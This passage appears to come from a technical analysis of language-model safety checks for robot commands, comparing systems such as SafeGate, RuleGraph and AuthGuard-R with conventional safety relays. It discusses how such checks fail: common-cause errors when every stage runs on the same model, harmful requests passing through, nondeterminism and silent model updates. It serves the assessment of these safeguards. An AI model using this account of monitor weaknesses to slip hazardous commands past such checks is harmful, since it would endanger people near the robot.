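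The checks also fail differently from safety functions. A broken wire to a pressure mat makes the robot's movement more restricted, but if SafeGate's model fails to list a hazard and nothing else casts doubt on the command, the fixed rules accept it. The system could instead ask a person about every command, but then it would save little work.

Using several stages doesn't solve this unless they fail independently. Taheri and colleagues ran every part of RuleGraph on GPT-4o in their main tests, so a hazard that the model fails to recognize could pass several stages. They argue that separate stages give the system more chances to catch an error. When they replaced the graph with a single planning stage, the number of harmful requests that got through rose from 0 to 2 out of 97. This increase fits their argument but is too small to show how independent the stages are. There is no accepted estimate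 of how often two calls to the same language model fail from a common cause.

A measured rate would also go out of date quickly, because the provider of a hosted language model can replace the model at any time, whereas the manufacturer of a safety relay can collect failure data on one design for years. Even an unchanged model may answer the same request differently, as Dorzhiev observed with settings meant to remove randomness. An integrator who relies on such a check would have to fix the model version and repeat the tests after every update. AuthGuard-R's comparison step is easier to assess because it is ordinary code with a defined result for each input, although the mission and object labels it receives can still be wrong.
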